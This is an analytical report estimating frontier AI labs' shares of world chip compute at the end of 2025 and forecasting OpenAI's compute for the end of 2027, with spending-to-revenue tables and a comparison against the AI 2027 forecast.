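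*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. These rates describe new chips only. The total tripled in 2025, partly because sales before the 2023 surge had been so small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate. Applying that rate to the 16 million chips running at the end of 2025 would give 100 million at the end of 2027.

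### What each lab had at the end of 2025

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into chips. Because OpenAI rented almost only Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity added each year held the mix of chips Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. It then divides the power for each kind of chip by the power one chip draws, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts on this measure, and a GB200 about 2,090. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or 480 GB200s with the computing power of 1,210 H100s.

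The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 16 million running worldwide. If only 12 million were running, OpenAI's share was 15%. Epoch AI estimates a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and other building needs, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five labs. The last column divides them by 16 million.

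| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

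The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were running, and that its AI lab DeepMind used 46% of those. Epoch admits that the 46% figure involves "significant guesswork". Revenue can't be used to check it, because DeepMind's compute budget comes from a parent company that earns most of its money from other businesses.

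These totals include compute for serving customers and for research as well as for final training runs. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion (60%) on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion (40%) on compute for serving customers. Final training runs use only part of the research share. At OpenAI in 2024, most research compute went to experiments and other research. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 H100s, while its AI lab had roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Forecasting the compute for one training run from a lab's total therefore requires a separate assumption about the share that run will use. Forecasters may soon have better data, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding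 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute.

### Compute spending and revenue

You found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's spending has grown unevenly, rising 5.8-fold from $433 million in 2023 to $2.5 billion in 2024, then 2.7-fold to $6.8 billion in 2025. It was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which implies growth of almost fivefold a year since 2025.

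The table divides each lab's spending by its revenue in the same period. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Lab and period | Compute spending | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6.8 | 4 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 16.3 | 13 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (expected) | 50 | 35 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 0.58 |

Dividing OpenAI's $50 billion by its latest run rate instead would give only 1.0.

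The labs treat cloud sales differently, which affects both their revenue and compute figures. Anthropic pays for the computing behind the Claude models that cloud companies sell, whereas in 2025 Microsoft paid for the chips it used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting those chips could raise the figure for OpenAI's compute by up to about 25%.

OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that its accounting method would cut Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by $8 billion, or about 27%. Subtracting only the cloud companies' share of sales would cut it by 8%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have subtracted the cost of the computing. If so, a forecaster who uses the lower revenue figure has to subtract the same cost from Anthropic's spending.

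### Checking spending against power

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending and the prices labs were paying for chips. Spending rose throughout 2025, so the total for the year understates the rate in December. If spending grew steadily, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by then. The resulting estimate is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of Epoch AI's estimate from power. At $24 billion a year, that works out to roughly the $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent calculated earlier.

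The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and power gives 384,000. OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025 according to the spending estimate and 4.5 according to the power estimate. If those rates continued for two more years, OpenAI would have 17 million or 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Epoch AI trusts the power estimate more because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at the end of each year, whereas yearly spending has to be converted into a rate for a single date.

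The match is worse for Anthropic. Its 1.19 million H100-equivalents are 68% of OpenAI's total, but it spent only 42% as much on compute in 2025. Epoch AI's figure relies on a 1.4-gigawatt estimate of Anthropic's capacity from an internal OpenAI memo, which could be biased because the two companies are rivals.

Late growth in spending explains only part of the difference. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, or $12 billion a year. At OpenAI's price, that would pay for 800,000 H100-equivalents, still below Epoch AI's 90% interval. But Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's data center in Indiana, probably up to 200,000 more at a site in Mississippi, and many rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. It therefore probably had more than 800,000 in total and paid less for each, since Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent. With 1.19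 million, it would have paid about $10,000 a year for each.

### OpenAI at the end of 2027

The table estimates OpenAI's compute in December 2027 both ways. The top-down estimate assumes that OpenAI's share of the world's compute grows by a third each year, as it would if OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's tripled. The bottom-up estimate counts only what OpenAI could pay for with 60% of its revenue.

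| Method | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Chips running, end of 2025 | 16 million | Epoch AI, one-quarter delay |
| | Yearly growth | 2.5× | Growth in new capacity |
| | Chips running, end of 2027 | 100 million | 16 million × 2.5² |
| | OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | 10.9% | 1.74 million ÷ 16 million |
| | OpenAI's share, end of 2027 | 19.3% | Growth by a third each year |
| | **OpenAI's compute** | **19 million** | |
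| Bottom-up | Run rate, November 2026 | $50 billion | Latest report |
| | Run rate, end of 2027 | $76 billion | Needed for OpenAI's 2027 projection |
| | Compute spending ÷ revenue | 0.6 | Close to Anthropic's multiple |
| | Compute spending | $46 billion a year | |
| | Price per H100-equivalent | $10,000 a year | $15,000, falling as chips improve |
| | **OpenAI's compute** | **4.6 million** | |

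Funding beyond revenue accounts for more than half of this fourfold gap. If OpenAI keeps spending 1.4 times its revenue, its compute budget is $106 billion a year, enough for 10.6 million H100-equivalents. Investors and lenders have to fund the spending above revenue, as they did for Anthropic's buildout.

Most of the remaining gap comes from assuming that OpenAI's share of the world's chips will grow. If its share stays at 10.9%, the top-down estimate is 10.9 million, almost the same as the bottom-up estimate with outside funding. By these inputs, OpenAI's revenue projection and current rate of spending would let it maintain its share but not increase it.

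OpenAI's planned power capacity, which Epoch AI reads as perhaps 12 gigawatts in 2027, implies somewhat more compute. That much power would run 11 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 chips, or 14.5 million if the chips were all GB200s, and Nvidia's next generation should provide still more. At the $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt from the first section's example, 12 gigawatts would cost $102 billion a year to rent before any profit for the owner, close to the $106 billion budget.

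### Prices and other users

The assumed price of $10,000 could be wrong in either direction. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is $39,000 per H100-equivalent a year, or $4.50 an hour. At that price, OpenAI's $106 billion would pay for only 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

Anthropic's third-quarter bill shows how much such prices can matter. It included $5 billion of short-term compute, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic paid Google's price for the short-term capacity and $10,000 for the rest, it had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Its share of the world's chips would then have risen from 7% at the end of 2025 to 9%, although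 its quarterly bill had more than tripled since the start of the year. Converting all of that spending at $10,000 would have given an estimate of 4 million H100-equivalents.

Companies that own their chips pay less because no cloud company takes a profit. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's chips cost under $8,700 a year per H100-equivalent in 2025, partly because Google designs its own. If that cost also fell as chips improved, $106 billion a year would pay for about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, slightly more than the top-down estimate. But an owner has to pay for the chips up front, and OpenAI doesn't have Google's profits to draw on.

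Other users may not give up their chips. Google and Meta need many of theirs to recommend posts and advertisements, which bring in most of their revenue. Smaller AI companies, users of open-weight models and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics also need compute, and cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity under long contracts. A lab can still gain share quickly when another user has chips to spare. Anthropic did this by renting Colossus 1, which held about 280,000 H100-equivalents, but it rented them from another frontier lab, so the labs' combined share didn't rise.

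### How each estimate limits the other

The share of the world's chips that a lab can afford is

*s* = (*m* × *R*) / (*p* × *W*)

where *R* is its revenue, *m* is its compute spending divided by revenue, *p* is the yearly price of an H100-equivalent and *W* is the number of H100-equivalents running worldwide. With revenue of $76 billion, a multiple of 1.4, a price of $10,000 and 100 million chips, OpenAI can afford 10.6%. A top-down forecast of 19% requires it to pay $193 billion a year, 2.5 times its revenue, unless chips are cheaper.

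World supply can also rule out a bottom-up forecast. If Anthropic's revenue run rate grew tenfold by the end of 2027, from $81 billion to $810 billion, and it still spent 58% of revenue on compute, it could pay for 47 million H100-equivalents at $10,000 each, or nearly half of the world's chips. Its demand would push up the price long before it rented that many, so it would get fewer chips for its money.

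A lab's compute can grow faster than world supply only while its share is rising. If its compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the world's by a factor of *w*, the time until its share rises from *s* to *S* is

*t* = ln(*S*/*s*) / ln(*g*/*w*)

Dean projected that the compute of AI 2027's leading lab would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. If a lab grows at that rate while world supply grows by a factor of 2.5, its share of that supply rises by 36% a year. The table gives the time from the end of 2025.

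| Who is growing 3.4× a year | Share at the end of 2025 | Years until half the world's chips | Years until all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| OpenAI, if only 12 million chips were running | 15% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 18% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| All five labs together | 38% | 0.9 | 3.1 |

On its own, OpenAI could keep growing at this rate into 2033, but if all five labs did so, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2029. How long one lab can keep up this rate therefore depends mostly on how fast its competitors grow.

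The labs would reach the limit sooner if their recent spending growth continued. If OpenAI's spending keeps tripling, Anthropic's keeps quadrupling and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the two labs alone would need all the world's chips by late 2028. If prices don't fall, they would reach that point in late 2030. Neither scenario is a sensible forecast of the labs' share, since other users would still be bidding for chips. Spending growth at one or both labs will have to slow, or chip supply will have to grow faster.

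### Supply responds slowly

So far, new chip capacity hasn't grown faster in response to the labs' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue growth sped up from 2024 to the summer of 2026, but growth in new capacity stayed near 2.5 times a year, and chip rental prices rose. Epoch AI sees some signs that capacity growth has slowed, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

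We would expect a slow response, since a new data center can take a year or two. Some suppliers have increased output quickly, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But one supplier's best quarter doesn't establish a faster trend for the whole industry.

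Once the labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can keep growing 3.4 times a year only if the total supply does too. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.6 annually. Spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.6 trillion in 2028 and $6.8 trillion in 2029, which is more than 5% of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

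The limit is looser for serving customers than for training. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents measure only that computing power, so they leave out much of the improvement. A lab whose share of the world's chips has stopped rising could still increase its sales faster than its chip count by serving more customers with each chip or charging them more.

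### Comparison with AI 2027

Dean's forecast for OpenAI's compute was close for 2025. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and at his growth rate it would have had 1.56 million a year later. Epoch AI's estimates for the same dates are 386,000 and 1.74 million. His starting estimate was too high and his growth rate was too low, so the errors nearly canceled.

The next table compares shares of the world's chips. The second column assumes that each share grows steadily from Dean's figure for 2024 to his figure for 2027. The share based on Epoch AI's figures depends on whether we divide by the 20 million chips sold or the 16 million running.

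| Lab | Dean's path, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, share of chips sold | Epoch AI, share of chips running | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.5% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 15–20% |
| Google DeepMind | 8.3% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 5.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 11% |
| xAI | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 12% |

OpenAI was nearly a year ahead of Dean's path judged by running chips, but only about four months ahead judged by chips sold. The smaller lead is probably the fairer comparison, because Dean's figures imply a world total of 18 million to 21 million chips at that date, which is closer to the number sold. The growth in new capacity measured since then also supports his total of 100 million for the end of 2027.

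Dean forecast spending of $16 billion for 2025, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion. His 2026 forecast of $40 billion falls between the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend and the roughly $28 billion Anthropic will spend if its fourth-quarter bill matches its third.

In Dean's forecast, the four labs in the table and Meta would together use 63% to 68% of the world's chips by the end of 2027, up from 38% in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. If their compute then kept growing 3.4 times a year while the world's supply grew 2.5 times, they would be using all of the world's chips within about a year and a half.
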